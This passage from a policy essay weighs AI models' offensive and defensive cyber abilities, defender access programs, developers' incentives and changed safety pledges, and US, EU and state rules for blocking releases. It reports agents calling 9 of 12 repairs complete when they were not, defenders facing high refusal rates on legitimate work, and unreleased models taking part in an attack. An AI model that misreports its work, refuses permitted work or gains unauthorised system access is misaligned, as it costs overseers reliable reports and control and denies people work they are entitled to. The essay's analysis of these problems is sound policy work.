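Landolt and colleagues had to estimate how good AI is at each task. Heldt, Turk and colleagues, a team that included two of the same researchers, measured it in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026) by giving AI agents flaws to attack and to repair. The five test environments were private and included real flaws that the team had reported confidentially and that nobody had yet patched, so the models could not look up published solutions as they can for older flaws. The researchers wrote programs that scored the results from 0 to 1, and a repair also had to keep the software working.

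| Private environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Scores were higher for repair in two environments and for attack in three. The researchers caution that the two scores follow different rules, so a gap of 0.1 means little. But in two of the environments, seven combinations of model and supporting software made real progress on attacks without producing any repair that earned credit.

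Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 flaws that were already public. GPT-5.5 successfully attacked 201 of them and repaired 178. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked 167 and repaired 120. The older GPT-5.3-Codex attacked 161 and repaired 175, though that difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 repaired only 3 more flaws than GPT-5.3-Codex but attacked 40 more, so most of its extra ability in this comparison was useful to attackers. Cryptographic software was an exception, with repairs succeeding more often than attacks in both environments tested.

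The study then tested the repaired software with further attacks. Another exploit succeeded in 92 (about 18%) of the 524 periods when the original exploit no longer worked. In a separate experiment, an AI attacker could read each patch and try again. It won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. That result looks worse than it is, because the attacker also won if the patch broke the program, and the rounds were not independent trials, since they came from continuing sessions.

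Commey's formula leaves out these failures, among other things. If 18% of fixes left another way in, the 64% chance of a useful one-year head start would fall to about 53%. The true failure rate could be lower than 18%, since the 524 periods include unfinished work and human reviewers would catch some bad patches. But reviewers cannot rely on the agents' own reports. In the private environments, 9 of 12 repairs that agents described as complete did not get full marks.

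Defenders should use the model to attack their own patches before shipping them. Each repair would take longer but be more likely to last. This is a good use of early access because attackers will attack the patches the same way as soon as they can.

### Who gets to count as a defender

When Anthropic chose Glasswing's members, it also decided which companies would have to protect themselves without the best available tool. OpenAI objected to this kind of choice a week later, writing that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to use clear criteria and identity checks instead of case-by-case decisions.

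Choosing who gets early access also affects competition between security companies. Early access could help CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security services, win customers from competitors who were not invited. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Large companies are better at lobbying than volunteers, however important the volunteers' software is.

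The best defense of Anthropic's approach is that a small group can protect many people if it maintains the right software. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, even without access to Mythos Preview. A small group is also easier to secure and monitor. If one verified user in 1,000 misused the model or lost control of an account each year, a program with 200 users would have about one such case every five years, while one with 5,000 users would have about five a year.

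This reply works only for flaws in shared software. An update from Microsoft will not fix a flaw in a town's own billing program or a network that a company set up badly. Those defenders need to use the model themselves or hire someone who can.

OpenAI's approach reaches more defenders, but OpenAI still decides what counts as proof and who gets the strongest model. It gave GPT-6 Cyber first to customers it had selected. When it previewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it limited access to a small group of partners at the US government's request and gave officials the partners' names, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*. By October, Anthropic was also taking applications for several levels of access, which made the two companies' methods much more alike.

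Published criteria are better than invitations because applicants can see which requirements they don't meet, and critics can check whether the developer applies its rules evenly. For the most dangerous models, a developer could sensibly start with the makers of widely shared software, then admit others by published criteria on a date set in advance.

#### Who was left out

Few of Glasswing's first members were power, water, healthcare or communications organizations. Anthropic added more of these in June, two months into a head start that lasted about five months. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had roughly 200 members at that point, at most 0.2% of the estimated number.

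Some defenders got access to a model that then refused to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many faced high refusal rates from the leading models, which was one reason OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber. After GPT-6 Cyber came out, some researchers still complained about the limits on Daybreak Blue. They argued that attackers can use open-weight models with the refusals removed, while verified defenders have to work around safeguards. OpenAI could partly address this complaint by moving more people to Daybreak Red, but that would also give more people the ability to attack.

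Other defenders were left out because they lacked staff. A volunteer who already has 30 unread reports gains little from a model that can write more, and a small hospital with no security team cannot install patches within hours, even if the companies that make them get the model early. A joint report by three security organizations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who find and exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative to support security professionals in its program who protect the power grid, water systems and similar services. If that money pays for people to test and install patches, it could help these defenders more than another few months of exclusive access.

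## Who decides, and whether the decision can be trusted

Anthropic decided when to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview and when to end it. Nobody else had to approve either decision, although the company's interests differ from the public's.

### Why a developer may release too much or too little

The decision rule compares the extra damage from a release with the benefit to everyone, but a developer has incentives to release more than this rule justifies. If criminals use its model to rob a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, while the developer may lose some customers or a lawsuit. If the developer delays a release, it loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors.

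But a developer can also gain by withholding. A model that is "too dangerous to release" sounds like a very good model, and worried legislators may pass rules that competitors find harder to follow. A developer that cared only about its own interests would withhold a model when

λD + P > R

D is the extra damage from a release (the left side of the decision rule), and λ is the share of it that falls on the developer. P is what the developer gains from publicity or favorable rules, and R is what waiting costs it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer bears a tenth of the damage and loses $80 million a year by waiting, and that withholding costs the public $200 million a year, as before:

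| Extra damage | Gain from publicity or rules | Best choice for the developer | Best choice for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | None | Release ($50 million is less than $80 million) | Withhold |
| $50 million | $100 million | Withhold ($105 million is more than $80 million) | Release |

Courts could correct the mistake of releasing a model that is too dangerous by making the developer pay for more of the damage. Liability does not correct the mistake of withholding a model needlessly, because the developer would still gain from the publicity. To catch that mistake, outsiders need evidence of whether the model is as dangerous as the developer claims.

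### The marketing charge

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting the rules written in one's own favor. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. That is plausible, but it does not answer the charge. People can profit from a danger they sincerely believe in, and the profit gives them less reason to check whether they are right.

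Anthropic faced the same charge when it withheld Mythos Preview. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become a new way of signaling "most powerful".

The software blog Tech Trenches bases its version of the charge on dates. Clark co-wrote a warning about self-improving AI that came out three days after Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock market listing, and Amodei's first essay on slowing down came out ten days before the launch of Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger admits there is no proof that anyone timed the warnings.

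The coincidence is less suspicious than it looks, because Anthropic had so many major events close together. Between June and November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, filed for its listing confidentially and then publicly, and began trading. Even without counting the company's other launches, about half of the days in that period were within 11 days of one of these six events, so a warning published on a random date would have had about an even chance of looking suspicious.

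The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, accepted Anthropic's claim that the danger was real, partly because the world's biggest technology and security companies had joined Project Glasswing and a false claim would quickly have backfired. This is a fair point, though partners with free early access had little reason to complain in public.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had not published a false-alarm rate or compared the model with ordinary bug-finding tools, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. Later checks partly addressed the first objection by confirming that most of the sampled flaws were real, though the model had overrated the severity of many. Together with AISI's tests, this suggests that Anthropic's claims were somewhat exaggerated but had a real basis.

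#### What withholding Mythos cost

The main evidence on commercial cost is Amodei's own account. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticized Anthropic's response to a backlash over its leaked AI safety bill. Amodei replied by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that one was to hold back Mythos-class models from February, when Anthropic first had them, until June, when it had stronger safeguards. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

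The claim is hard to check because only Anthropic knows what it could have sold, but it is at least consistent with how quickly Anthropic's competitors advanced. About six months after February, an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. For four of those months, the public could not use any Mythos-class model.

Two things probably made the loss smaller. Anthropic could still use the model in its own research, so it gave up more of its commercial lead than its technical lead. It may also have lacked the computers to serve everyone, and R&D World thinks this shortage helped shape the decision. Anthropic's chatbot had been down for about 27 hours over the preceding 90 days (98.73% uptime).

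A shortage of capacity would explain a high price or a waiting list better than it explains giving a list of defenders up to $100 million of free use. Caution and the shortage may both have played a part, but a company short of capacity gives up less by being cautious.

### How Anthropic's promises changed

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to release a model it found too risky until it had sufficient safeguards. The policy sorted models into safety levels, and Anthropic promised to define Level 4 by the time it had a Level 3 model.

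In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections, mainly because the model might help people make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had not published the detailed warning tests for Level 4 that its 2023 promise required. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic also denied that it could change its commitments at any time, saying that its board had to approve changes and consult a trust that the company describes as independent. But the board did not need the trust's approval, and nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the original promise.

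In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a much more important promise, its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic cited competitive pressure, according to the TBPN Digest article that also described the attack on the Mexican government.

A serious argument for this change is that pausing prevents little damage if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, and may leave the least careful developer in the lead. But in a close race every developer can make the same argument, so none ever has to pause. The change also removed the promise to pause just as models were becoming dangerous enough for it to matter.

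According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic indicated in June that it would not pause alone and that any slowdown had to be coordinated worldwide. Five months later, it took a small pause on its own, of the kind it no longer promised, by postponing the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

#### A delay that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic used the delay to improve the new model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and that Amodei expected this work to recover some of the lost time.

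WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before. At that rate, a six-week delay covers about as much progress as 12 weeks would have a year earlier.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough to end the delay. However, the company had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market filing of 26 October. A false statement there carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. The filing is better evidence than the essay, but it does not let anyone check the dates.

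Anthropic's share price is also weak evidence of whether investors saw the delay as good publicity. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, so many funds had to buy it regardless.

An outside evaluator could verify such a delay if the developer gave it the planned start date in advance and access to the training computers' logs. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from August to October, so this would not be a big step. But Zvi argues that AI companies have not given evaluators the full "employee-like access" they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Start dates and computer logs reveal much less than a training method does, so protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to withhold them.

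### Employees who doubt that some models can be released

Six days before Amodei's essay, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

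Axios relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, some of whom worked outside the two companies. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter, so readers cannot tell from the article how common their view is. Its headline, about models "too powerful to ever release", is stronger than the debate the article describes. Still, the account fits what the companies have done in public. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic disclosed that it had no plan to release "Model 2".

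The employees' main fear was that people could not control the models, though they also mentioned rapid progress in cybersecurity. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

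Anthropic is right about this. Thieves can steal an internal model, and unreleased models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that keeps its best model for itself also benefits from using it while customers and independent testers have no chance to find its faults. Regulators therefore need to be able to examine models that a company uses but does not sell.

### Who else can stop a release

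By December 2026 several governments had rules or agreements on powerful AI models, but few of these allowed anyone to stop a release:

| Measure | Binding? | What triggers it | Does it cover hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | No | A planned release of a powerful new model | Yes, this is its main concern |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | A company's decision to sign | Partly |
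| US export controls | Yes | A government order | Yes, in the case of Claude Fable 5 |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Putting a model with "systemic risk" on the EU market | Yes |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Yes, but New York's only from January 2027 | Developing one of the largest models | Partly |

#### The United States government

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June. It praises the administration for removing "bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models so that they can find and repair software flaws. The order does not require developers to give this access, and it expressly states that it is not meant to create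 a licensing system.

The government finalized a testing framework under the order in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Developers can give officials up to 30 days with a model before release. But the framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not tell what counted as a bad result or what officials would do about one.

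The government acted against Claude Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. It used binding export controls but had no published standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify them. The United States thus had a voluntary system for testing models and a compulsory one for restricting them, with no clear connection between the two.

The accord of 29 September is voluntary as well. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and it relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December. They have until 31 December to set up an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they will control their models.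 By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum standards for those controls, and an independent committee of each company's board must have met to review compliance.

The controls are supposed to keep models from unexpectedly gaining access to computer systems. That goal covers models that hack on their own more clearly than it covers criminals who misuse models. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to offend a client. Without a penalty for ignoring a bad audit, the deadlines will produce more information but may not stop a release.

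#### Europe and the American states

The EU has the strongest standing power of these governments. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must assess and reduce such risks, including those from offensive hacking abilities, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

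Companies do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission will often intervene after attackers have had a chance to use it, and too late to recall open weights. The act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, so it does little about a model that an American company uses only internally.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so it is one of the few laws that cover models that are not for sale. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

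California's definition of catastrophic risk is a poor fit for misuse by hackers. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directs the model at every step might not qualify, and neither would a thousand separate break-ins that cost $2 million each.

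### Amodei's proposal for a power to block releases

In June 2026 Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests of AI models, like those for cars, airplanes and drugs. He argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). OpenAI had published a proposal eight days earlier, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that its evaluator would have no power to block a release.

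According to The Decoder, Anthropic's proposal covered only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power."

Anthropic's lobbyists were offering Congress a much weaker bill in the fall. Under a draft that leaked in October, only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, Tech Trenches reports. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety, though Anthropic soon said it would change that part.

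By 30 November, Amodei was asking for more than he had in June. His new proposal would let regulators block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, and would let states pass stricter laws. It would cover the unreleased models that worry the employees in the Axios report. But it is an outline, not a bill, so the October draft is still the best guide to how Anthropic would write such a power into law.

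#### The case against it

Some critics distrust the regulator more than the developers. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The 18-day shutdown of Claude Fable 5 gives this objection some force.

Le Pogam also argues that established companies would write the rules and keep newcomers out. Anthropic's size limits would protect most small companies, but a newcomer trying to catch up would have to exceed them. Tech Trenches points out that the newcomer would then pay the same compliance costs as established companies with far less money. The government could reduce this problem by paying for the tests itself.

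Zvi worries instead that the rules would be too easy to satisfy. A company that wanted to mislead regulators could write a risk report that met every formal requirement, and an audit achieves nothing if failing it has no consequences. Zvi adds that Anthropic already has one safety framework to comply with California's law and a separate policy of its own.

An American regulator could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing its model's weights, so before blocking a model, the regulator would have to consider whether hackers could get a similar one elsewhere, as a developer should.

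These objections are better reasons to limit the power to block a release than to reject it. A regulator should have to show, under a published standard, that the expected damage exceeds the benefit, and a court should be able to review the decision within days. An emergency order could take effect immediately but expire unless the court confirmed it. For open weights, the review has to come before publication.

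### What Congress might do

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a bill in September that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. In the House, the FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the act originally barred states from adding certain obligations, but Representative Lori Trahan announced in November that stricter state laws would survive.

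Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and some Republicans also want limits on AI. But as of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on the main elements of a law or on what should happen to state rules, according to AP. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry. If he vetoed a bill creating a power to block AI programs and every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.
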